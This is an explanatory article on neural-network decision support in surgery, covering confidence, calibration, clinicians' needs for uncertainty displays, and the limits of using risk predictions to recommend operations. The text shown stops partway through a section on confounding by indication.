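# Neural network decision support in high-stakes surgery: what clinicians need and how to judge its confidence

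## Surgical decisions and the networks that advise on them

Decision support in surgery is software that gives a clinician information, a prediction or a recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician. Hospitals have long used simple versions, mostly risk scores that add up points for age, illness and type of operation. Newer systems use neural networks, programs that learn from examples such as labelled video frames or past patients' records instead of following rules written by a programmer. These systems can trace a blood vessel on live video, estimate the chance that a patient's liver will fail after surgery, or propose a drug dose during an operation.

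There is plenty of research on these networks, but its coverage is uneven. *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum* (Alghoul, Awad and colleagues, 2026) covers 55 publications from 2019 to 2025. Only four dealt mainly with the operation itself, against 15 on the period before it, and 47 were reviews. Most of the research measured how well a model predicts something, and much less looked at what surgeons did with the prediction. Rohatgi and Mathur (2026), in *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, judged most applications to be at an early stage.

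### Five decisions

How much a neural network can help depends a good deal on how much time the surgeon has to decide and whether the decision can be reversed. In *Decision Fatigue in the Attending Surgeon*, Rodriguez-Reyes, Salem-Hernández and colleagues (2026) proposed classifying decisions during an operation by these two factors, among others. Their research framework still needs testing on surgeons at work, but the same two factors are also useful for classifying decisions before and after the operation.

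| Decision | Time available | What the surgeon can undo | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to operate | Usually days or weeks; minutes or hours in an emergency | Everything, until the first incision | Harm from an operation the patient did not need, or a disease that advances untreated |
| Which operation | Usually the same days or weeks | The plan, but rarely the removal of an organ | A second operation or lasting loss of function |
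| Where to cut and how much to remove | Seconds for a cut, minutes for the extent of a removal | Too small a removal, by taking more; never too large a one | A severed duct, vessel or nerve, or tumour left behind |
| When to stop or change plan | Seconds in a haemorrhage, otherwise minutes | A decision to carry on, until something goes wrong | A larger wound than necessary, or an injury from persisting too long |
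| How to care for the patient afterwards | Hours or days, less if the patient deteriorates | Most drug doses and monitoring plans, but not lost time | Late treatment of bleeding, infection or a leak |

The first two decisions leave time to think but are still hard. In *Exploring what is reasonable*, a study of how vascular surgeons reason about risk, one surgeon said, "Sometimes it's most right to do nothing." For *Factors Affecting Surgical Decision-making*, Gunaratnam and Bernstein (2018) interviewed 32 surgeons and trainees in Toronto about choosing between operations, which surgeons usually do without guidelines or top-grade evidence. This lack of guidance leaves plenty of room for advice, but it also means that developers often have no agreed right answer to test the advice against.

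The case for decision support is clearest when the surgeon is choosing where to cut, as in gallbladder removal. The surgeon has to divide the cystic duct, the short tube that leads out of the gallbladder, and spare the common bile duct, which drains the liver. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, put major bile duct injury at about 0.15–0.36% of keyhole operations. They cite an analysis of 252 injuries that traced 97% of them to a visual illusion. Typically, the surgeon mistook the common duct for the cystic duct and cut where they intended to. Repair usually means joining the bowel to the remaining bile ducts, and *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury in 2025* describes patients who need repeated interventions and have lifelong illness. A hospital that removes 500 gallbladders a year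 would expect only one or two major injuries in that time, so it could not tell from its own figures whether a new system had helped.

How much tissue a surgeon should remove may depend on what kind of tissue it is. Sturgeon, a neural network, helps with this decision by classifying brain tumours from their DNA during surgery.

Changing plan often means converting from a keyhole or robotic approach to open surgery. In *Real-world performance of the SSI Mantra™ robotic system*, surgeons converted 152 of 3,694 robotic operations (4.1%), with rates as high as 17.7% for some procedures. *Open conversion for laparoscopically difficult cholecystectomy is still a valid solution* argues for setting a time limit in advance and converting without hesitation, since a prolonged operation carries its own risks. A warning therefore needs to arrive before that limit to be of much use.

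After an operation, a prediction is useful mostly because it gives early warning. The review *Artificial intelligence in esophageal cancer* describes a model that follows laboratory results after surgeons remove the oesophagus and predicts leaks from the join between the remaining ends a day before clinicians diagnose them.

### Systems that perceive, predict or recommend

Perception systems mark or identify what is in front of the surgeon. In *Real-time anatomy recognition in laparoscopic liver resection using video segmentation AI model*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a network called Vivim to colour in two kinds of liver vessel on live video: the Glissonean pedicles, sheathed bundles that carry blood in and bile out, and the hepatic veins, which drain the blood. The surgeon can check these markings against the tissue, at least when the vessel is in plain view. Other networks outline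 the anatomy around the pituitary gland at the base of the brain, and surgeons in London used an AI system to guide a brain tumour operation in May 2026, according to TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* (2026).

A predictive system estimates a patient's risk of an outcome. The network in *Development and Internal Multicenter Validation of a Deep Learning Model* (2026) estimates the risk of liver failure after a surgeon removes part of the liver for cancer. It uses data from before the operation and, where available, measurements from the operation. A single patient can't show whether a 30% risk was accurate, because that estimate is compatible with the liver failing or not failing. Checking it takes many cases. Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues (2026), in *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality*, tested their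 models of surgical complications on 508,097 hospital encounters.

*Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends treatment during an operation. Every 15 minutes, it proposes how much intravenous fluid and how much vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give, choosing from five levels of each, or 25 possible combinations. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for the actions that earn the most reward. The system earned 15 points if the patient's kidneys escaped injury over the next three days, lost 15 if they did not, and lost 1.75 for low blood pressure. These values reflect a judgement about how much each harm matters, and an alternative scheme that the team tried produced doses less like the physicians'.

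The network chose the same vasopressor level as the physicians 69% of the time on past operations that the developers had kept out of training. A program that always recommended no vasopressor would have agreed at least half the time, because the median dose per interval was zero. The network was tested only on records, so it is not known whether the other 31% of its choices would have been better or worse for the patients.

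In practice, these three kinds of system can overlap. For example, a red outline around a duct is almost an instruction not to cut it.

### How a network arrives at a probability

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers. Tao and colleagues shrink each video frame to 512 by 512 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 786,432 numbers. A patient record is a shorter list containing age, blood pressure, laboratory results, and yes-or-no facts recorded as ones and zeros. The network's first layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple function (such as setting negative totals to zero) and passes the results to another layer that does much the same. Vivim has about 60 million parameters.

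The last layer produces one score for each possible answer, or class. Scores can be any size, positive or negative, so a formula called the softmax converts them into shares that add up to one:

$p_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$

Here $s_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $e$ is about 2.718. Suppose one pixel's scores are 2 for pedicle, 1 for vein and 0 for background. Raising $e$ to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. A network that outlines vessels repeats this for every pixel and colours those where a vessel has the largest share. A yes-or-no prediction needs only one score $s$, which the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts to a probability, so a score of −2 becomes a risk of 12%.

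The 67% is the simplest form of confidence, the number or display that indicates how likely a network's output is to be right. The arithmetic does not guarantee that the figure is accurate, because the softmax would turn any three scores into what look like probabilities. The dosing network does not use a softmax, because its 25 scores estimate future reward and the program takes the highest.

Training connects the scores to what the images actually show. The parameters start out more or less random. A training program runs through examples with known answers, computes a penalty for each output and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the share that the network gave to the right answer. In the example above, the penalty is 0.41 if the pixel really shows a pedicle and 1.41 if it shows a vein. After many thousands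 of rounds, the parameters encode whatever patterns reduced the penalty, useful or spurious. Singh, Dangi and Pokharel (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, point out that a clinician cannot tell from millions of such parameters which features of a scan led to a diagnosis.

The reference standard, meaning whatever developers score an output against, also needs scrutiny. It can be a later laboratory diagnosis, a patient's outcome or an expert panel's judgement, but for anatomy it is usually surgeons' labels. In *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), two surgeons independently marked 18 kinds of organ and instrument on frames from stomach operations, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Such labels contain mistakes. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that people who label vessels can include a spot of blood by accident,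 which lowers the score of a network that draws the vessel correctly.

Predictions can usually be judged against a firmer standard. For example, a patient's liver either met the definition of failure or did not. Recommendations have the weakest standard. The model in *When Should I Be Associating a Lateral Extra‐Articular Procedure*, which advises on adding a second procedure to a knee ligament reconstruction, learned largely from expert surgeons' decisions. *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT)* describes similar models for patients with walking problems. Their developers acknowledge that the models answer the question "What would Gillette do?", referring to their own centre, and that the centre's past practice may not have been the best available.

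### A perfect ranking with false probabilities

Discrimination is how reliably a model gives higher scores to cases that have the condition or outcome than to those that don't. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the patients to whom it gives an 80% risk of a complication will go on to have one. A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated, as an example with four imaginary patients shows.

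| Patient | Stated risk of a leak | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Leak |
| B | 90% | No leak |
| C | 85% | No leak |
| D | 80% | No leak |

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every patient who had the complication is paired with every patient who did not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher score to the patient who had it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Here the model ranks all three pairs (A with B, A with C, A with D) correctly, so its AUC is 1, the maximum.

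However, the stated risks add up to 3.5 expected leaks, and there was one. If those risks were correct, A would be the only patient with a leak in about one in 350 such groups. Dividing every risk by ten would keep the ranking perfect but lower the expected number of leaks to 0.35.

A surgeon weighing an operation against its alternatives needs to know how large the risk is, so an AUC alone is not enough. The oesophageal leak model has an AUC of 0.87, but that doesn't show whether about 30% of patients given a 30% risk go on to have a leak. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery* (2026) set out to assess discrimination and calibration separately in 35,702 adults. Its models were not neural networks, but the distinction applies to any model that outputs a probability.

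Both properties can deteriorate when a system moves to another hospital. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a network was trained on and those it is used on. Cosma and colleagues list possible causes in gallbladder surgery, including more severe inflammation, a different camera and a different operating technique. Vivim's Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the surgeons' outline to 1 for a perfect match, fell from 0.71 to 0.62 on video from a hospital that had supplied no training data. When the network also had to tell the two kinds of vessel apart, the score fell only from 0.66 to 0.65, so the size of the drop is hard to predict. Singh and colleagues cite a review of models for diseases of the brain's blood vessels in which only 10 of 60 studies reported a test on outside data.

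An explanation is information that a system shows with an output about how or why the network reached it. *Can surgeons trust AI?* (Brandenburg, Müller-Stich and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds. A system might list the facts that contributed most to a patient's predicted risk, highlight the part of an image that most affected the result, or show similar past patients and whether its predictions for them were correct. It might also answer "what if" questions, such as how the advice would change if the patient were five years younger.

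### Why an operation is harder than a scan

A radiologist can enlarge a scan, return to it later or ask a colleague, whereas a surgeon works from a moving picture of organs that change shape as they are pulled. Zhang and colleagues note that a model of the stomach built from a preoperative scan soon stops matching the organ itself. Blood and smoke also cover important structures, and *Automatic recognition of anatomical structures and surgical phases*, on robotic surgery of the oesophagus, warns that networks which treat all parts of the image equally do worse when this happens.

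A network can also process video quickly but be slow to detect a vessel. Vivim processes 25 frames a second, or about 40 milliseconds per frame, but it lagged by about two seconds when a vessel came abruptly into view, because it needs several frames to build up evidence. Tao and colleagues emphasise a shorter delay of 0.22 seconds, which they measured when part of a vessel disappeared from view. The longer delay matters more for safety, because the surgeon may not have noticed a vessel that has just appeared.

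Brandenburg and colleagues observe that surgeons often have little time to question a recommendation. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* describes how one person at a robotic console may control three instruments and the camera with no sense of touch. An explanation that takes half a minute to read may suit a clinic appointment but be useless when a vessel is bleeding. Zhang and colleagues let users switch off individual organs and instruments to reduce clutter. They also added a separate monitor to show the coloured outlines more clearly, but the surgeon has to look away from the main picture to consult it.

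## Writing down what surgeons need from the system

A useful requirement specifies a measurement that could show the system has failed, such as how often a vessel outline marked 90% certain is in the wrong place. Clinicians often say that decision support should be intuitive and trustworthy, but developers and hospitals can't use that as a requirement because no result would show that the system had failed to meet it. Interviews and surveys help identify what clinicians need, but few of them specify how to measure it.

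Some of these needs were already known. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians in Toronto about two imaginary systems, one that warned of cardiac arrest and one that ranked new arrivals by urgency. The clinicians treated a certainty score as a sort of explanation. They also suggested that a system should report a result only when it was very certain, because they already had too many alarms. Examples of similar patients did not appeal to them when time was short. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* drew on focus groups with 21 critical care providers, who all wanted to know how well a model performed. Those who understood modelling also wanted to know how its developers had built it.

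### More help with seeing than with deciding

Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026), in *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, showed 53 surgeons pairs of still images from robotic operations on the oesophagus, one plain and one with an AI overlay. The surgeons rated the usefulness of five functions from 1 to 5. Recognising anatomy scored 4.57 and detecting structures at risk 4.45. A language model (a neural network trained on text, and often images, that answers questions in prose) scored 3.94. Decision guidance came fourth with 3.51, ahead of recognising the current step of the operation with 3.36. Surgeons also disagreed more about decision guidance (standard deviation 1.15) than about anatomy (0.54).

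This is weak evidence that guidance would not help. A score of 3.51 is above the middle of the scale, and 42 of the 53 surgeons had never used an AI tool during an operation. It is also hard to judge advice about a decision from one still image. The team had not validated its questionnaire, and it found its first respondents at a course on minimally invasive surgery, which probably attracted people who like new technology.

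Other surveys found similar but more mixed preferences. In *Robotic vs. laparoscopic surgery at the operational level*, 20 of 55 surgeons chose AI navigation or guidance as the new robotic function they most wanted, and 17 chose it as the one they least wanted. An earlier survey in Germany, *Technological advancements in surgical laparoscopy considering artificial intelligence*, found that 67.3% of respondents wanted a system to show anatomical landmarks and 57.4% wanted warnings of tissue damage, while 80.7% wanted a self-defogging camera lens.

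Surgeons gave a better reason for resisting advice when the developers of MySurgeryRisk, the complication models described earlier, showed them a prototype. *Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance* (Davidson, Ray and colleagues, 2025) describes 11 design sessions with 20 surgeons and anaesthesiologists at one academic hospital. Participants liked the prototype for planning an operation and for talking to patients, but not for deciding whether to operate, which one said "feels icky to me." One focus group pointed out that the models had learned only from patients who had surgery. A 20% risk of a complication doesn't help much with that decision unless the surgeon also knows the risk of leaving the disease untreated, which can't be estimated from those patients' records.

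Perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during heart surgery, also wanted to keep control. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with eight of them on a mock-up. The perfusionists welcomed a "second pair of eyes" but wanted to be free to ignore it, because they would not always have time to respond. They also wanted to adjust the alert thresholds, since hospitals differ in how they run the machine.

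### Questions about the data behind a prediction

Before acting on a risk score, clinicians in the MySurgeryRisk sessions wanted to know which facts went into it and how much each one counted. This mattered because medication lists in their record system were often out of date, and the system rarely held a reliable note of whether the patient could climb a flight of stairs, which anaesthesiologists considered very informative. One surgeon asked how the model would handle cholesterol results more than a year old. Participants wanted MySurgeryRisk to show when data were missing.

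Surgeons also wanted to see which risks they could reduce before the operation. "If he quits smoking… what will happen?" one asked. A model can easily recalculate the score with "smoker" changed to "non-smoker", but the new score is based on patients who did not smoke, and this patient's risk after quitting may be different.

Participants most often suggested a personal record of predicted and actual complications among their own patients. Nearly all wanted the tool inside the existing record system. Their existing risk calculator required them to type in the data, so they tended to use it only for patients they already thought were at high risk. An automatic score might identify high-risk patients they hadn't suspected. However, 11 of the 16 surgeons were still in training, and everyone worked at the hospital that had built the tool.

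Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to compare their own patient with the patients in the training data, and especially to know which patients the developers had left out. To show why this matters, Mingels cites a breast cancer tool built to predict recurrence after curative treatment. Others used it to guide the choice of first treatment, and its recommendations were inadequate.

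The clinicians were also dissatisfied with the AUC, the ranking measure from the previous section. One said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still strike the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for a particular question. The clinicians wanted to know when a result was "good enough" to base a treatment on, but disagreed about how good that was. The AI experts said that the limitations sections of model documents were often too vague, and that developers could not write good warnings without clinicians. Eight of the 26 clinicians Mingels invited took part, and none was a surgeon.

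### Five displays on one pituitary image

Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, asked the narrower question of what should appear beside a network's outlines to help a surgeon judge them. They chose pituitary surgery through the nose, where the carotid arteries run close to both sides of the gland. All 47 neurosurgeons in the study had at least a year's experience of the operation. Thirty-two were consultants, and 33 worked in the UK or the US.

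All respondents saw the same still frame with the same kind of outlines. The team then added five displays, one at a time and in random order. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 whether each display was satisfying, detailed enough and useful, and whether it helped them understand how the AI worked and how accurate it was.

| Display | What the surgeon saw | Mean rating | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
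| Certainty map | Dark blue where the network was certain of a structure, yellow-green where it was not | 4.18 | Clutters the picture and covers tissue |
| Certainty score | One percentage for each structure | 4.08 | No agreed cut-off, and no sign of where the doubt lies |
| Scene similarity score | One percentage for how closely the scene resembled the training images | 3.80 | Too general, and unclear what "similar" means |
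| Nearest neighbours | Two similar training images, each with a similarity score | 3.68 | Three pictures at once are confusing, and small differences in anatomy matter |
| Saliency map | Colour over the regions that mattered most to the network's output | 3.62 | Picks out obvious anatomy more than dangerous borders, and does not show certainty |

Both certainty displays scored significantly higher than each of the other three. The difference between those two, the map and the score, could easily be chance. So could the differences among the bottom three, so the saliency map's last place is weak evidence that it is worse than the other two. The surgeons' ranking of all five displays together with the plain outlines was more damaging, because neither the saliency map nor the nearest neighbours ranked significantly higher than the outlines alone.

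The survey's comments are more useful to a developer than its scores. One surgeon asked about the certainty score, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?" That question cannot be answered from the survey, because the answer depends on whether the 75% is accurate and on how much worse it is to injure the artery than to stop early and leave tumour behind.

Another objection was that a single percentage does not show where the network is unsure. In this survey, the score represented the average certainty across all the pixels in a structure. Suppose the network is 98% certain of nine-tenths of an artery's pixels and 50% certain of the rest, which lie along the edge next to the drill. The average is 93%, which hides the uncertainty about the pixels that matter most. A map would show it, and one surgeon liked the map for that reason, having noticed that certainty was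 low along the inner border of the carotid.

A third surgeon worried about anchoring, the tendency to judge a number by the numbers near it. An 80% might look fine beside scores in the 60s and unacceptable beside scores in the 90s, although the risk of drilling would be the same. Others disliked having to look away from the operation to read figures in a legend. The map avoids that problem, but its colours lie over the tissue the surgeon is trying to see.

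The study has serious limits, most of which Khan and colleagues acknowledge. Respondents saw one frame, with no bleeding, movement or time pressure. The displays were mock-ups. The team added the percentages in PowerPoint and painted the colours in an image editor, choosing values that looked plausible. Surgeons were therefore rating the idea of an accurate certainty display, and a real one that showed high certainty when it was wrong would have looked just as good. Some may have been satisfied with an explanation they had misunderstood. The team also offered respondents co-authorship, which may have skewed the sample towards people already interested in the project.

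### Numbers or maps, more detail or less

The neurosurgeons disagreed more than the averages suggest. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was only 0.31 for their rankings of the displays. Some found a number quick and "concrete", while others found it strenuous to interpret and wanted colours. Several asked to switch between the two or combine them. Overall, the group thought numbers were more practical during an operation and maps were better for teaching afterwards.

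Surgeons also differ on how much of the system's uncertainty they want to see. In *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues interviewed 20 operating-room staff, ten of them surgeons (the abstract gives 22 interviews). The interviews covered GoNoGoNet, a network that marks safe and unsafe areas to dissect during gallbladder removal. One surgeon wanted to see the overlay "only at 90% or higher confidence". Others wanted a yellow zone that would prompt them to slow down. A 90% cutoff gives a cleaner picture, but surgeons then can't tell whether an unmarked area has nothing to mark or the network is unsure. Another surgeon feared that a zone marked safe could falsely reassure a surgeon, who would then cut the bile duct.

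Surgeons disagree just as much about whether the overlay should stay on. In *Optimising the Usability of AI Driven Augmented Reality Displays of Critical Structures*, 38 neurosurgeons preferred simple outlines that appeared beneath the instruments and that they could switch on themselves. Some of the surgeons Lia and colleagues interviewed also wanted to switch the overlay on for a quick check, while others expected to leave it running.

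Letting the surgeon control when the overlay is on creates a safety problem, because a surgeon who feels sure of the anatomy has little reason to use it. In most of the bile duct injuries described earlier, the surgeon misread the anatomy and cut exactly where they intended. One surgeon in the SMART-OR interviews saw the main benefit as a warning that interrupts a colleague working "on autopilot", which requires a system that runs in the background and can give warnings automatically. A sensible compromise is an overlay that the surgeon controls, plus a separate alert for a few dangerous structures.

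The four perfusionists who compared explanations for Seelam and colleagues preferred a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no checks, to a chart of probabilities. Their preference seems to differ from the neurosurgeons' because they were looking at a recommended action and wanted to check the reasoning behind it, while the neurosurgeons were looking at an outline and wanted to know where it might be wrong. A developer should probably not assume that a preference about one kind of output applies to another.

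Clinicians also disagree about how much explanation they want. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, tested three types of explanation on 39 nurses and physicians, using a network that predicts when ward patients will deteriorate. Thirty of the 39 wanted only the few most important factors, and 18 wanted several types of explanation together. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging from scans, the deepest explanation produced the strongest trust but added to the mental load. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* measured how closely pairs of clinicians agreed when rating the same explanations. No pair reached a kappa of 0.4, the study's threshold for moderate agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

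Some clinicians want little explanation. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, which covers software that reads heart tracings, most clinicians did not need to know how an algorithm worked if it was accurate enough. "I actually want to know less," one said, because emergencies left no time for explanations. Participants in the MySurgeryRisk sessions had similarly come to accept their existing risk calculator after reading the validation papers. One said, "Okay, fine, I'll use this black box."

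Published evidence of accuracy can therefore serve part of the purpose for which developers often use explanations. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, found a similar view among 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia, who valued explanations most in complex cases, for junior staff and while a tool was new. When two methods gave different reasons for the same alert, these clinicians were not very concerned as long as the alert was correct. Every alert in the study's scenarios was correct, but staff on a ward can't know at the time whether an alert is correct, and an odd explanation may be their only clue that something is wrong.

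The practical answer to most of this is to present information in layers, with a short result first and more detail for anyone who asks. The people Mingels interviewed also suggested this. Layers do not settle every dispute, though. The AI experts wanted software to refuse patients outside its intended group, but some clinicians objected that they could judge such cases themselves. One cited a 72-year-old who is fitter than many people in their sixties. The clinicians also disagreed about pop-up warnings, because people who tire of them stop reading them.

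### A favourite display may change nothing

These preferences would matter more if people performed better with the displays they liked. Heiliger, Heiliger and colleagues (2023), in *AR visualizations in laparoscopy*, tested this with 50 medical professionals and five ways of drawing blood vessels in a surgical simulator. One style was the favourite of 55% of participants, but their accuracy in sorting vessels by depth did not differ significantly between the styles.

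*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the same thing outside medicine, using visual reasoning puzzles. Participants' accuracy rose from 24.6% without AI to between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, but adding explanations, heatmaps or stated probabilities did not improve accuracy significantly over showing the prediction alone. Participants still rated some of the displays as clearer than others.

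Showing uncertainty can also have unintended effects. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), it made expert users less confident in their decisions. That might be harmful or helpful, because people about to follow bad advice should be less confident. A study has to record whether the advice was right to tell which it was. *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, a randomised study, compared users' work with the correct answer. Clinicians who saw confidence labels and read background on the model trusted the AI less when it was poor. Their typical performance was not significantly better than that of the group without these additions, but it varied less from person to person when the AI was inaccurate.

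Surgeons can also like a system that adds to their workload. In *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, 19 neurosurgeons performed simulated operations with and without AI outlines. They rated the system highly usable and their technique improved with it, but their workload score rose from 22.3 to 26.4. Asking them only whether they liked the system would not have revealed this increase.

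The surveys are still useful, because a surgeon who finds an overlay irritating will turn it off, and then its accuracy hardly matters. Some objections, such as the missing cut-off or the legend off to one side, are also specific enough to test. But surveys can't show that a popular design makes surgery safer.

### Requirements that a system can fail

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes a sensible experiment that compares a prediction alone, the same prediction with an explanation, and the same prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. The experiment could use existing measures. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) includes work that counted how often people agreed with right outputs, rejected wrong ones and agreed with wrong ones.

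The table applies this approach to the needs above. The pass marks are suggestions, since there were none in the interviews and surveys. A hospital's surgeons should set their own before anyone runs the test, because it is tempting to lower a mark after seeing the result.

| Need | Measure | What would count as a pass | Do current studies report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty figures that are accurate | On the hospital's own cases, the share of outputs at each stated certainty that prove right | Outputs marked 75% are right 70–80% of the time, for each critical structure separately | Not in the survey by Khan and colleagues, who used invented values and call for this check |
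| A cut-off for action | Error rate above the cut-off, and the answer rate (the share of cases in which the system still gives an answer) | Errors stay below a limit that surgeons set in advance, with answers in at least half of cases | No. Lia and colleagues report a wish for 90%, with no error rate attached |
| Doubt shown in the right place | Share of outline errors that fall inside the area marked uncertain | At least 95% of errors beside the carotid, with no more than a fifth of the outline marked | No. Khan and colleagues measured only how much surgeons liked the map |
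| A display that surgeons can read while operating | Time to a correct reading, and workload, in simulated surgery | Correct within two seconds, with no rise in workload | Partly. Workload rose in *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* |
| A warning when the patient is unlike the training data | Share of deliberately unsuitable cases that trigger a specific warning, and of suitable ones that trigger a false one | At least 95% of unsuitable cases and at most 5% of suitable ones | No. Mingels records the need but did not test a system |
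| Missing and outdated data made visible | Delete or backdate facts in test records and check the display | The display names every altered fact that the model uses | No. Davidson and colleagues record the request |
| Feedback on past predictions | Share of predictions that the system later pairs with the patient's actual outcome | At least 95% within 60 days of surgery | No. It was the most common suggestion to Davidson and colleagues |
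| Explanations that help people catch errors | Right outputs accepted and wrong ones rejected, with and without the explanation | More wrong outputs rejected, and no fewer right ones accepted | Some do, including work covered by *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* |

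## Checking that a prediction can support a recommendation

A model can predict very accurately how patients will fare after an operation without showing who should have one. Recommending an operation requires comparing the outcome with it to the outcome without it, but doctors see only one of these outcomes in any patient. The focus group that objected to MySurgeryRisk's training data had noticed this problem.

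| Patient | Risk of death with surgery | Risk of death without surgery | Effect of surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 30% | 22 points lower |
| B | 2% | 1% | 1 point higher |

If a hospital ranked these patients from lowest to highest operative risk, B would come first, because 2% is lower than 8%. But only A benefits from surgery, and B is slightly safer without it. A better model of operative risk would not correct the order, because the figures in that column are already exact.

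The last column shows the individual treatment effect, which for death is

$\tau(x) = P(Y^{(1)}=1 \mid x) - P(Y^{(0)}=1 \mid x)$

Here $x$ is what the record contains about the patient, $Y^{(1)}$ is the outcome if the surgeon operates, and $Y^{(0)}$ is the outcome if the surgeon does not. An outcome of 1 means death. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, point out that nobody can observe the effect on a single person. A model can only estimate the average effect among patients with similar records, although researchers usually call that an individual effect too.

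Subtracting one estimate from another also combines their errors. Suppose a model's estimate of the risk with surgery is typically off by 3 percentage points and its estimate of the risk without surgery by 4. If the two errors are independent, the typical error in the difference is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ points. With an error of that size, A's estimated benefit of 22 points is still clear, but B's estimated harm of 1 point could easily be a benefit.

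If the errors are not independent, the error in the difference can be smaller or larger than this. With estimates off by 3 and 4 points, the difference would be off by only 1 point if both were too high, but by 7 if one were too high and the other too low. A developer therefore can't work out the error in a treatment effect from the accuracy of each risk model alone.

### What MySurgeryRisk predicts

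MySurgeryRisk, for example, is a strong predictor but estimates only one of the two risks. The version that Ren and colleagues tested uses 99 facts recorded before an operation to predict admission to intensive care, use of a ventilator, acute kidney injury and death in hospital. On 97,532 later operations not used in training, its AUC ranged from 0.92 for kidney injury to 0.95 for death.

Calibration was also good. Predicted and observed risks agreed closely up to 40% for all four outcomes, and across the whole range for intensive care and kidney injury. Above 50%, the models overstated the risks of ventilation and death. Ren and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have watched those patients more carefully and prevented some of the harm. If so, the predictions describe a patient's risk under these hospitals' usual care, and care elsewhere could differ. The data came from 14 institutions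 in one Florida network, and the team has not yet tested the models outside it.

Although the model's AUC was 0.95, only 4% of the patients it flagged for death at the team's chosen cutoff died, because fewer than 1% of all patients did. The type of operation was also the most influential input in all four models, so some of the AUC probably comes from separating riskier operations from safer ones. That doesn't help a surgeon who is considering a particular operation for one patient.

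These models use XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. *Interpretable Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Dynamic Predictions of Postoperative Complications* (Shickel, Loftus and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network that predicts nine complications, using data from 52,529 operations at one centre. With data from before and during surgery, its AUCs ranged from 0.80 for wound complications to 0.93 for prolonged ventilation. It outperformed logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, on all nine. For death, its AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

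For eight of the nine complications, one of the network's four strongest predictors was whether the record contained a body mass index measurement from the past year. Patients with a measurement had a higher predicted risk, but the value of the index was among the top 20 predictors only for death. Skipping the measurement would not make surgery safer, so a fact can predict an outcome well even when changing it would not help the patient.

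Shickel and colleagues suggest that predictions of postoperative complications could inform decisions about "the appropriateness of surgery". These predictions cover only the risk with surgery, not the risk without it, and even the risk with surgery can be incomplete. *Dynamic predictions of postoperative complications*, which describes a later version trained and tested on 67,481 operations, excluded patients who died on the operating table. Its predicted risk of death in hospital therefore leaves out the risk of dying during the operation.

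Predictions for epilepsy surgery have the same gap. *Seminars in epileptology* reports a concordance (a measure similar to the AUC) of 0.72 to 0.81 for online calculators that predict seizure control and mental function after an operation. But a patient deciding whether to have surgery also needs to know what would happen on medication alone.

### Surgeons do not choose patients at random

One way to estimate the operation's effect is to train a second model on patients who did not have it and subtract one prediction from the other, but this goes wrong if the two groups differed to begin with. Such differences can come from confounding by indication, in which the reasons for choosing a treatment also affect the outcome, typically because sicker patients get different treatment.

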